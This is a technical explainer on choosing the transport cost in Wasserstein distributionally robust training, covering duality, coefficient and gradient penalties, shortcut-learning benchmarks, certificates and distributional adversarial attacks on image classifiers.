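# Choosing the transport cost in Wasserstein robust training of neural networks

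## Background: Wasserstein uncertainty sets and shortcut learning

Wasserstein robust training fits a predictive model, such as a neural network that classifies images, to perform well on every data distribution close to the training data. A function called the transport cost determines which distributions count as close. It assigns a cost to changing one example into another, for instance by brightening a photograph or replacing its background, and a distribution is close if the total cost of changing the training data into it is small. The method belongs to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the study of decisions that perform well when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

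In image classification, one hope is that Wasserstein robust training will reduce shortcut learning, in which a network relies on something that merely accompanies the label in the training data, such as the scenery behind a bird. Whether it does depends heavily on the transport cost.

### From average loss to worst-case loss

A classifier with parameters θ takes an input x, such as an image, and predicts its label y. A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how wrong the prediction is. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts θ to minimise the average loss over the n training examples. This average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution P̂, which gives each training example probability 1/n.

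That is a sensible goal if future examples come from the same source as the training examples. A distribution shift is any departure from this assumption. Familiar kinds of example may become more or less common, new kinds may appear, or the same input may start to go with a different label. DRO prepares for such departures by replacing the single distribution P̂ with a set 𝒰 of distributions, the uncertainty set (much of the literature writes "ambiguity set"), and solving a min-max problem:

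min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒰 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ]

Chen and Paschalidis (2020) point out in *Distributionally Robust Learning* that this can be read as a game in which the modeller picks θ and an adversary then picks the most damaging Q in the set. If 𝒰 contains only P̂, the problem reduces to ERM. If 𝒰 is very large, the adversary can pick distributions that will never occur, and guarding against them makes the model less accurate. Most of the difficulty in DRO therefore lies in choosing 𝒰.

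### The Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein robust training takes 𝒰 to be a ball around P̂, and measures its radius with the Wasserstein distance. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain the distance as the minimum cost of turning one pile of dirt into another. The piles are two probability distributions P and Q. A coupling, or transport plan, π is a joint distribution whose marginals are P and Q, and π(z, z′) is the amount of probability that the plan moves from z to z′. If c(z, z′) is the price of moving one unit of probability from z to z′, the cheapest plan costs

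W_c(P, Q) = min over couplings π of Σ π(z, z′) · c(z, z′)

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous distributions. When both distributions sit on finitely many points this is a linear programme: the amounts leaving each point must add up to its probability under P, and the amounts arriving must add up to its probability under Q.

A small example shows the calculation. Points A, B and C lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3. P puts probability 0.5 on A, 0.5 on B and 0 on C. Q puts 0.2 on A, 0.5 on B and 0.3 on C. Here are three of the many plans that turn P into Q.

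| Plan | Total cost if price = distance | Total cost if price = distance² | Longest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 0.3 from A to C | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Move 0.3 from A to B and 0.3 from B to C | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Move 0.5 from A to B, 0.3 from B to C and 0.2 from B back to A | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2 |

If the transport cost is distance, the minimum total is 0.9, because 0.3 of the probability must cross the gap of length 1 from A and 0.3 must cross the gap of length 2 to C. Two plans achieve this minimum. Squaring the distance breaks the tie, because one long move then has a higher transport cost than two shorter moves covering the same total distance.

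The columns correspond to the three versions of the Wasserstein distance that recur in the literature. W1 uses the distance moved as the transport cost, and here it equals 0.9. W2 uses the squared distance and takes the square root of the minimum total cost, which gives √1.5, or about 1.22. W∞ is the smallest possible length of the longest single move, regardless of how much probability moves, and here it equals 2.

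The Wasserstein uncertainty set with radius ρ consists of every distribution Q with W_c(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ, meaning every distribution reachable from the training data at a total transport cost of at most ρ. (A W2 ball of radius ε is the same set with squared distance as the transport cost and ρ = ε².) The version of the Wasserstein distance affects how the adversary can trade the amount of data it moves against how far it moves it. With ρ = 0.1 and transport cost equal to distance, the adversary can move 10% of the data by one unit or 1% by ten units. With squared distance, it can still move 10% of the data by one unit but only 0.1% by ten. A W∞ ball has no such trade-off, because the adversary can move every example by any distance up to the radius.

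Kuhn and colleagues interpret the radius as the largest estimation error the modeller wants protection against, since a finite sample never matches its source exactly. To protect against distribution shift, the radius must cover a real change in the distribution as well as sampling error. A duality result replaces the search over all distributions in the ball, which seems infeasible for a neural network, with a separate search around each training example.

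### Reaching examples outside the training data

The main alternative is a ball defined by an f-divergence (also written φ-divergence), which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same example. For distributions on a finite list of points it has the form

D(Q, P) = Σ p · φ(q/p)

where p and q are the probabilities of a point under P and Q, and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Taking φ(s) = s log s − s + 1 gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and φ(s) = (s − 1)² gives Pearson's χ². In the three-point example both are infinite, because Q gives probability to C and P gives it none. The same happens with any Q that includes an example missing from the training set. A KL or χ² ball around P̂ therefore holds only reweightings of the training examples, a limitation that Chen and Paschalidis think could hurt generalisation.

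The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues shows that the rule holds for divergences whose φ grows faster than linearly, but it has exceptions. Total variation, with φ(s) = ½|s − 1|, stays finite when new examples appear. Its balls exclude them only if that restriction is added by hand, as in much of the DRO literature. Even without the restriction, total variation does not depend on how far away a new example is. In the three-point case, P and Q are 0.3 apart whether C is at position 3 or 3,000.

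F-divergence balls and Wasserstein balls are more closely related than they look. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) recasts the worst case over an f-divergence ball as a transport problem with an added constraint, in which moving an example has infinite cost and changing its weight has finite cost. On this account, an f-divergence ball already implies an extreme choice of transport cost, whereas a Wasserstein ball lets the modeller make the cost of moving an example finite. Chen and Paschalidis recount an image-retrieval example by Gao and Kleywegt in which a KL-based set favours a pathological distribution over the true one, because KL doesn't account for similarity between colours. The Wasserstein distance avoids this error if the transport cost reflects that similarity.

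The distance, however, takes any such notion from the cost c. Suppose A is a photograph of a gull over the sea, B is the same photograph slightly brightened, and C is the same gull pasted in front of a forest. If c compares pixels and takes the values used above, Q is at distance 0.9 from P, outside a ball of radius 0.5. If c largely ignores backgrounds, so that c(A, C) = 0.1 and c(B, C) is at least 0.1, the distance drops to 0.03 and Q is well inside the ball. The cost need not itself be a distance. For example, it may be higher for a change than for its reverse.

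### Shortcut learning and its benchmarks

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes spurious correlations as "misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold". When the task is to name the bird in a photograph, the bird itself is a core feature because it determines the label in any location. The background is a spurious feature, since it merely happens to correlate with the label in the training data. A network that has learned to rely on the background makes a shortcut failure when it mislabels a bird because that correlation no longer holds. Much of the evidence on shortcut learning comes from three image benchmarks.

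Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built to study shortcut learning. They cut birds out of photographs in one existing collection and pasted them onto scenes from another, using oceans and natural lakes as water backgrounds and bamboo or broadleaf forest as land backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

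CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, and the spurious correlation is already present in the photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (less than 1%) show blond men, so a network can do well on average while treating "male" as evidence of dark hair.

Coloured MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is a dataset of handwritten digits labelled as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). A random 25% of the labels are flipped, and each digit is then coloured red or green according to the resulting label. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. Because of the flipped labels, a model that recognises every digit correctly scores just 75%, while a model that uses only colour scores about 85% in training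 and 10% at test. Colour therefore predicts the training labels better than the digit does, whereas in Waterbirds the bird always determines the label.

In Coloured MNIST, the probability of the label given the image also changes between training and test. By the stated probabilities, a red 3 is labelled "high" about 65% of the time in training and less than 4% at test. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares this design with a variant that uses the same colours and digits. Colour still correlates with the label in the variant, but the probability of the label given the image stays fixed, so the learner faces a different problem.

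### Worst-group accuracy and group DRO

Average accuracy hides shortcut failures. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on data distributed like the Waterbirds training set, but would get every waterbird on land wrong. Researchers therefore usually split the test set into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report accuracy on the model's worst group. Waterbirds and CelebA have four groups each. The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero. The gap is smaller for real networks but still large. With standard settings, the ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Coloured MNIST does not need this split because the reversed correlation in its test set exposes the shortcut directly.

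How accuracy is measured affects how far scores can be compared. In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, half the birds of each class appear on each background, because a skewed test set would leave too few examples in the rare groups for a stable estimate. Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. They choose hyperparameters and stopping times by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) does the same. This selection uses group labels, even when the training method is presented as not needing them. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data.

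Group DRO builds these groups into training. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the group distributions P₁, …, P_m, so the adversary can change how common each group is and nothing else. The worst mixture always puts all its weight on a single group, and the problem becomes

min over θ of [ max over groups g of E_{P_g}[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ]

This set is small and well targeted, but someone has to name the spurious feature in advance and label every training example with its group. (The model does not see the group labels at test time.) Group DRO can also give the 56 waterbirds on land more weight, but it cannot add new examples, and a large network can fit all 56 and still misclassify new ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine it with strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly.

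A Wasserstein set requires no group labels and can contain images absent from the training data, such as new images of waterbirds on land, but it requires a choice of transport cost. Suppose that labels cannot change. Splitting the backgrounds evenly within each class of the Waterbirds training set means giving 45% of the images the other background. If each replacement costs b, a radius of 0.45b is enough to include the result. For coloured MNIST, matching the test set's colours means recolouring 75% of the digits. Assigning a low cost to background or colour changes would bring these distributions within a modest radius. The costs of other changes matter just as much, because the adversary makes the changes that raise the loss most within that radius. If reshaping a gull into a sparrow while keeping the label "waterbird" also has a low cost, training will push the network to ignore the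 bird's shape, which is the feature it should use.

Chen and Paschalidis advise that the transport cost should reflect what the modeller knows about the data. With shortcuts, the modeller often does not know which features are spurious, and so does not know which changes to an example should have a low transport cost.

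## How the transport cost decides what a model is penalised for

The duality result that replaces the search over distributions with a search around each training example also shows what the transport cost penalises. For a linear model, the cost becomes a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and for a network it becomes, approximately, a penalty on how sharply the loss responds to the input.

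### Strong duality and the robust surrogate loss

For any radius ρ > 0, strong duality states that

max over Q with W_c(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

where

φ_γ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) = max over (x′, y′) of [ ℓ(θ; x′, y′) − γ · c((xᵢ, yᵢ), (x′, y′)) ]

(Where no maximum exists, "max" stands for the least upper bound.) The left side is the worst-case loss that robust training minimises. On the right, φ_γ is the robust surrogate loss. The adversary may change a training example into any other example, but γ times the transport cost is subtracted from the resulting loss. Leaving the example unchanged has zero transport cost, so the surrogate is never below the ordinary loss. The term γρ is the transport budget ρ multiplied by the same penalty rate γ.

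The right side is never smaller than the worst-case loss. The transport cost to any distribution in the set is at most ρ, so the expected loss under that distribution is at most γρ plus the expected value of the loss minus γ times the transport cost. That expected value is at most the average surrogate. Every γ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and by strong duality the lowest of these bounds is exact.

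Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove this by treating the worst-case loss as a function of the radius ρ. The function rises with ρ and is concave, because the adversary first makes the changes that add the most loss per unit of transport cost. A concave curve is the lower envelope of its tangent lines, and γ is the slope of the tangent at ρ, or the rate at which the worst-case loss grows as the radius increases.

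If the loss on a single example rises by 2 for each unit the adversary moves it, and the cost is squared distance, a move of length t gains 2t − γt². This is largest at t = 1/γ, where it equals 1/γ. For a radius ρ, minimising γρ + 1/γ over γ gives γ = 1/√ρ and an extra loss of 2√ρ. A radius of 0.01 therefore gives γ = 10 and an extra loss of 0.2. Quadrupling the radius to 0.04 halves γ to 5 and doubles the extra loss to 0.4.

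The theorem holds under weak assumptions about the cost. Earlier proofs assumed, for instance, that the cost was a norm or a power of a metric. Zhang and colleagues need only a measurable, non-negative cost that is zero when nothing changes, together with a technical condition that lets the adversary plan separately for each example. A finite training set meets that condition. The cost may even be infinite for changes that the modeller wants to forbid. The radius must be positive, however. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss that is 0 at the only training point and 1 everywhere else, for which the worst-case loss jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the adversary has any budget.

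The cost must also grow at least as fast as the loss when an example moves far from its original position. Otherwise, the surrogate is infinite for every γ and the problem has no useful solution. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016), which contains an earlier general duality theorem, treats this growth condition as a guide to choosing the cost.

A common simplification for networks is to minimise the average surrogate loss with γ fixed, rather than minimising over γ as well. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the budget and penalty versions match, up to technical details, when the training problem is convex in the parameters, but may differ when it is not, as is the case for networks. A fixed γ corresponds to some radius for each setting of θ, but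 that radius can change during training.

The maximisation inside the surrogate can also be hard. It becomes easy if the cost is squared Euclidean distance, labels are fixed, the loss has second derivatives of at most C with respect to the input, and γ is above C/2. The inner objective is then concave, so gradient ascent from the training example can find its single peak. A smaller γ allows larger changes to the input, but gradient ascent is no longer guaranteed to find the maximum.

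### Linear models: a penalty on the coefficients

A linear classifier with coefficients β predicts the label y = ±1 of an example x as the sign of βᵀx. Its margin on the example is m = yβᵀx, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is max(0, 1 − m), and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose the cost of changing x into x′ is ‖x − x′‖ for some norm, and labels cannot change (κ = ∞).

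Moving the input by δ lowers the margin by at most ‖β‖∗ ‖δ‖. Here ‖β‖∗ is the dual norm, defined as the largest value of βᵀδ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. Both losses rise by at most one unit when the margin falls by one, so if γ is at least ‖β‖∗, no change repays its cost and the surrogate equals the ordinary loss. If γ is smaller, the adversary can profit without limit by pushing the example ever farther in the worst direction. The best γ is therefore ‖β‖∗ itself, and

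worst-case loss = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢβᵀxᵢ) + ρ‖β‖∗

where L is the hinge or logistic loss. W1 robust training is then exactly ERM with a norm penalty. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove the result and observe that the penalty on a coefficient vector is greatest when moving data along that vector is cheapest. (A finite label cost adds to the surrogate the option of flipping the label.)

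Regularisation methods that practitioners already use can be seen as implying a transport cost. A Euclidean cost gives a penalty of ρ‖β‖₂, because the Euclidean norm is its own dual. Ordinary weight decay penalises the square of that norm, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that for each ρ there is a weight on the squared penalty that gives the same solution, and vice versa. A cost equal to the largest change in any single feature gives the lasso penalty, ρ times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

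The formula assumes that inputs can take any real value. Pixel intensities are bounded, and restricting the adversary to valid images can only lower the worst-case loss, so for images the formula is an upper bound. The worst-case distributions behind it can also be unrealistic. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues construct a sequence of distributions that approaches the worst case by moving a vanishing fraction of one training example's probability mass farther and farther away. If some example already lies on the steepest part of the loss, as a hinge-loss example with margin below 1 does, moderate moves can raise the expected loss just as much. With the logistic loss they raise it less, because the loss approaches its steepest slope only at infinity. The penalty may therefore be sensible even when the distributions that justify it do not resemble a plausible shift.

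Other versions of the Wasserstein distance change how the penalty combines with the loss, but keep the dual norm. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) shows why. As the data distribution ranges over a ball of radius ε with fixed labels, the distribution of the margin ranges over a one-dimensional ball of radius ε‖β‖∗. The cost therefore affects a linear model only through this second radius, however many dimensions the input has. The following results are for radius ε, with ε = ρ for W1.

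| Ball | Loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Hinge or logistic | Average loss + ε‖β‖∗ |
| W2 | Squared hinge | (√(average loss) + ε‖β‖∗)² |
| W∞ | Hinge or logistic | Average loss after every margin falls by ε‖β‖∗ |

Wu and colleagues prove that, for balls other than W1, a convex loss gives the additive form (average loss plus a multiple of ε‖β‖∗) only if the loss is linear or an absolute value. The exact additive result for hinge and logistic losses therefore holds only for W1 balls.

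### Cheap directions carry the largest penalty

A weighted cost ‖Λ(x − x′)‖₂ lets the modeller set different prices for different directions. If Λ is diagonal with entries λ₁, λ₂ and so on, changing feature j alone by one unit costs λⱼ. To find the dual norm for a symmetric, invertible Λ, substitute u = Λδ. The largest value of βᵀδ subject to ‖Λδ‖₂ ≤ 1 is the largest value of (Λ⁻¹β)ᵀu subject to ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1, which is ‖Λ⁻¹β‖₂. With the W1 ball and hinge or logistic loss, the penalty becomes

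ρ‖Λ⁻¹β‖₂ = ρ √(β₁²/λ₁² + β₂²/λ₂² + …) for a diagonal Λ

Cutting a feature's transport cost to a tenth makes its coefficient count ten times as much in the penalty. A low cost means the adversary can change the feature easily, so training makes the model rely on it less. It is easy to misread a low cost as meaning that the feature is unimportant to protect.

*Data-driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2017) derives the weighted penalty for logistic regression and for the square root of the mean squared error in linear regression. (Its Λ is ΛᵀΛ in the notation used here.) It defines the cost as a squared distance, but its proof for logistic regression uses the unsquared distance, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that the additive form fails for logistic loss in a W2 ball. *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally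 Robust Optimization* (2018) finds that weighting the cost adds little computation for linear models, even when the weights vary from one example to the next.

Blanchet and colleagues require every direction to have a positive transport cost. The surrogate loss also covers a cost of zero. If changing feature j has zero cost and βⱼ is not zero, the adversary can lower the margin without limit, and the worst-case hinge or logistic loss is infinite. Keeping the loss finite therefore requires βⱼ = 0, whatever the radius, because zero-cost changes are always within it. The same holds for combinations of features. If adding an equal amount to every pixel has zero cost, the coefficients must sum to zero, so uniform brightening does not change a linear classifier's output. An infinite cost for changing a feature removes its coefficient from the penalty.

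Even a plain Euclidean cost weights the features, because it depends on their units. Dividing a feature by ten before training has the same effect as setting its λ to 0.1. Standardising the features, or scaling pixels to lie between 0 and 1, is therefore already a choice of weights. Researchers can also learn Λ from data. Blanchet and colleagues do this with labelled pairs of examples, and *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) trains the matrix itself.

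### Networks: a penalty on the input gradient

A network has no single vector β that describes how its output responds to the input. Close to a training example, however, its loss is roughly linear, and the input gradient ∇ₓℓ, which records how the loss changes with each input value, takes the place of β. García Trillos and García Trillos make this precise for Wasserstein balls of order p between 2 and ∞. Their result also applies, with minor changes, when labels are fixed. With radius ε,

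worst-case loss = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε · [ (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)‖∗^q ]^(1/q) + O(ε²)

where 1/p + 1/q = 1. In a W2 ball the penalty is ε times the root mean square of the gradient norms, and in a W∞ ball it is ε times their average. A weighted cost again divides by the prices, since the relevant norm is ‖Λ⁻¹∇ₓℓ‖₂. If changes to some part of the image are cheap, training puts most pressure on the network's sensitivity to that part.

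O(ε²) means the error is at most a constant times ε² as the radius shrinks. The constant depends on how fast the gradient can change, and the theorem assumes a single bound on the second derivatives for all parameter values. García Trillos and García Trillos also assume bounded training data. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero, violate the smoothness assumption because their gradients jump where a unit switches on or off. Even for a smooth network, the approximation is informative only while ε is small enough for the gradient at the training example to describe how the loss changes over the whole move.

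Replacing a background changes an image too much for a first-order approximation of the loss to be reliable. Suppose a classifier with logistic loss has a margin of 10 on a training photograph, and a new background lowers the margin by 18. At a margin of 10 the loss has a slope of only about 0.000045, so the first-order estimate of the increase in loss is about 0.0008. The margin actually falls to −8 and the loss rises to about 8, roughly ten thousand times the estimated increase. A confident network can therefore have tiny loss gradients on its training images and still depend on their backgrounds. Determining how much a gradient penalty reduces reliance on spurious features requires experiments rather than the first-order formula.

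The first-order theorem also leaves out W1, where the adversary can send a little probability a long way and so may exploit a steep slope far from any training example. For this case Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give an upper bound. Write the network as a sequence of weight matrices W₁, …, W_M, each followed by an activation function with slope at most 1. If labels are fixed and the loss has slope at most 1, the worst-case loss is no more than

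(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_M‖

Each ‖W_m‖ is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. This bound holds at any radius, but it may be far too high, since the layers need not all stretch the same direction. Computing a network's steepest slope exactly is NP-hard even with two layers of ReLUs. The transport cost affects only the first layer's factor in the bound, which changes from ‖W₁‖ to ‖W₁Λ⁻¹‖ under a weighted cost. The later factors apply equally to core and spurious features.

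### A worked example with two features

A dataset with one core feature and one spurious feature shows how much the transport cost can matter. The figures below are a worked calculation, not the results of a published experiment. The core feature s equals the label, which is +1 or −1. The spurious feature, the background b, equals three times the label in training, so it always has the same sign as s. At test time b flips sign while s and the label stay the same.

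A linear classifier with coefficients (β_s, β_b) has the same margin, β_s + 3β_b, on every training example. Any coefficients that make this margin at least 1 give zero hinge loss, including (1, 0), which uses only the core feature, and (0, 1/3), which uses only the background. Both are equally good solutions under ERM, but robust training picks the coefficients with the smallest penalty.

With a Euclidean cost, the penalty is proportional to √(β_s² + β_b²). The coefficients that minimise this penalty while reaching a margin of 1 are proportional to the features, which gives (β_s, β_b) = (0.1, 0.3). The background contributes 0.9 of the margin, so when it flips, the margin becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and the classifier gets every example wrong.

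Now set Λ = diag(1, 0.1), so that the transport cost of changing the background is a tenth of what it was. The penalty is proportional to √(β_s² + 100β_b²). At the minimum, β_b = 3β_s/100. A margin of 1 then requires 1.09β_s = 1, so (β_s, β_b) is about (0.917, 0.028).

| | Euclidean cost | Λ = diag(1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of flipping the core feature | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of flipping the background | 6 | 0.6 |
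| Coefficients (β_s, β_b) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.917, 0.028) |
| Margin in training | 1 | 1 |
| Part of that margin due to the background | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Margin after the background flips | −0.8 | +0.83 |

The Euclidean cost favours the background because its two values are farther apart. Flipping the background costs 6, while flipping the core feature costs only 2, so the background appears safer to use. If a unit change to the background costs λ and a unit change to the core feature costs 1, the margin after the background is flipped is (1 − 9λ²)/(1 + 9λ²). This is positive only when λ is below one third, where flipping the background costs less than flipping the core feature. Discounting the core feature instead lowers the margin further, to about −0.998 with Λ = diag(0.1, 1).

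Adjusting the radius cannot achieve the same effect as changing the cost. With the Euclidean cost and hinge loss, W1 robust training returns (0.1, 0.3) for every positive radius below √10 (about 3.16), which is the cost of moving a training example to the origin, where the two classes meet. Above that radius, the penalty outweighs any gain from fitting the data, and both coefficients drop to zero. The classifier does not switch to the core feature at any radius. With the weighted cost, the corresponding limit is √1.09 (about 1.04), and the classifier relies mainly on the core feature at every positive radius below it. Both classifiers fit the training data perfectly and with the same margin, so the choice of cost alone has reversed which feature the model mainly uses.

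## The case for norms on the input

An input-space cost measures the change from one image to another with a norm on the raw pixel values. The usual choices are the Euclidean norm and the ∞-norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The main argument for such a cost is that it does not depend on a trained model. The modeller fixes it before training, so the same test can be used for networks trained in different ways. Anyone with the two images can also check whether an attack stayed within its budget, by subtracting one from the other and taking the norm of the difference.

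Researchers already compare networks in this way. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) takes its networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. RobustBench scores each network under a standard budget of 8/255 in the ∞-norm (8 of the 255 brightness levels) or 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. A fixed norm also supports certificates, which are proven limits on the damage any change within the budget can do.

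### Training with a squared Euclidean cost

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, set the transport cost between images to the squared Euclidean distance and the label cost κ to infinity. They fix the penalty γ instead of the radius ρ, which duality turns into a separate problem for each example. Training repeats three steps:

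1. Draw a training example (x, y).
2. Starting from x, use gradient ascent on x′ to increase ℓ(θ; x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖₂². Sinha and colleagues take 15 ascent steps in their supervised experiments.
3. Update θ to reduce the loss at the resulting image x̂.

Step 3 needs only the ordinary gradient of the loss at x̂. A small change in θ also moves x̂, but the objective in step 2 is flat at its maximum, so that movement has no first-order effect. The whole procedure takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training methods.

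Step 2 reliably finds the maximum when γ exceeds C/2, where C is again the bound on the loss's second derivatives. Along any straight line, the penalty adds −2γ to the objective's second derivative and the loss adds at most C, so the objective is concave. Sinha and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, training approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex loss.

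The same condition keeps the changes small. At the peak, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the penalty, so the image has moved by ‖∇ₓℓ(θ; x̂, y)‖₂/(2γ). When γ is above C/2, this distance is less than the gradient norm divided by C. Sinha and colleagues therefore claim guarantees only for "small to moderate" robustness.

The argument also works only for some networks and norms. ReLU networks have no finite C, and finding their worst perturbation is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues use exponential linear units, a smoother activation function. The argument also fails for a squared ∞-norm cost, which depends only on the largest pixel change. Smaller changes to other pixels add nothing to the penalty, so it does not curve the objective in every direction. Sinha and colleagues offer a heuristic for that cost, but without the guarantee.

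### What the certificate covers

The certificate of Sinha and colleagues concerns the distribution P₀ from which the training data came. With high probability, for every θ, ρ and γ at once,

max over Q with W_c(Q, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε_n

The first two terms on the right are the dual bound computed on the training data, and ε_n allows for sampling error. For a fixed γ, the dual bound is a tangent to the curve of worst-case loss against radius, touching it at ρ̂, the average squared distance by which step 2 moved the examples. One trained model therefore has a bound at every radius, and the bound is tightest near the radius ρ̂ it reached in training.

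The sampling term, ε_n, is a serious weakness. It grows with the complexity of the network, and Sinha and colleagues concede that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use. They leave ε_n out when they plot the certificate. Computing the dual bound on a labelled test set removes ε_n but guarantees performance only for distributions near those test examples. Either way, φ_γ must be the true maximum. If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the computed number is too small to be a valid certificate.

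In their experiment on MNIST, the handwritten digits from which Coloured MNIST was made, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images when γ was about 0.37. Every method they compared, including ERM, reached at least 99% test accuracy, but their model made the fewest errors under gradient-based attacks in both the Euclidean and ∞-norms. When they halved γ to allow larger changes, the inner problem stopped being concave for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between methods shrank. Compared with models trained specifically for large ∞-norm attacks, theirs did better on clean images and small attacks but worse on large attacks.

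They also tested the idea on a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright for up to 400 steps. They perturbed the cart's simulated state during training and changed the physics during testing.

| Test environment | Mean steps, ordinary training | Mean steps, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

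Here small changes to the state helped with a large change in the environment. The state was just the pole's angle and its rate of change, both relevant to the task. Distance between such states is far more meaningful than distance between photographs, so the result is weak evidence about images.

### Equal and unequal budgets across examples

The most common form of adversarial training is Wasserstein robust training with a W∞ ball. Moving one example leaves the allowance for the others unchanged, so the worst case splits into separate problems:

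max over Q with W∞(Q, P̂) ≤ ε of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x′, yᵢ)

The right side is the usual "pointwise" objective. Practitioners typically approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and projects the image back onto the ball whenever it leaves.

When the order p is finite, all examples share one perturbation budget. Suppose that four correctly classified images lie at distances 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 5 from the nearest image that the network misclassifies. A W∞ adversary with radius 1 can cause errors on the first two, so accuracy falls to 50%. A W2 adversary with radius 1 can use a total squared distance of 4. Moving the first three images takes 0.25 + 1 + 2.25 = 3.5, and the remaining 0.5 is enough to move 2% of the fourth image's probability, so accuracy falls to about 25%.

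Bai and colleagues turn this into an attack. To first order, a W2 adversary maximising the loss moves each image in proportion to its gradient norm, whereas a W∞ adversary moves every image the same distance. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, suits the attack poorly because it keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so the adversary wastes budget moving that image further. Bai and colleagues therefore use a loss that becomes flat after misclassification.

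They tested leading RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. At 8/255 in the ∞-norm, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of pointwise attacks, and 45.46% under their W2 attack. When the W2 attack used cross-entropy instead of the flattened loss, accuracy was 61.32%. At 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, average accuracy was 75.78% under the pointwise attacks and 61.69% under the W2 attack.

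An attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) compares attacks with a radius of 8/255 in the ∞-norm on a ResNet-18, a common image network, with 84.59% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a W2 ball, W-PGD, the attack that Bai and colleagues introduced, reduced accuracy to 46.71%. A stronger new attack, which builds a distribution out of adversarial images, reduced it to 31.42% when W-PGD supplied the images and 25.19% when it used its own search. In a W1 ball, the new attack reduced accuracy to 12.89%, while the strongest pointwise attack in the comparison reduced it only to 55.54%. A radius is therefore hard to interpret unless the order p is also given.

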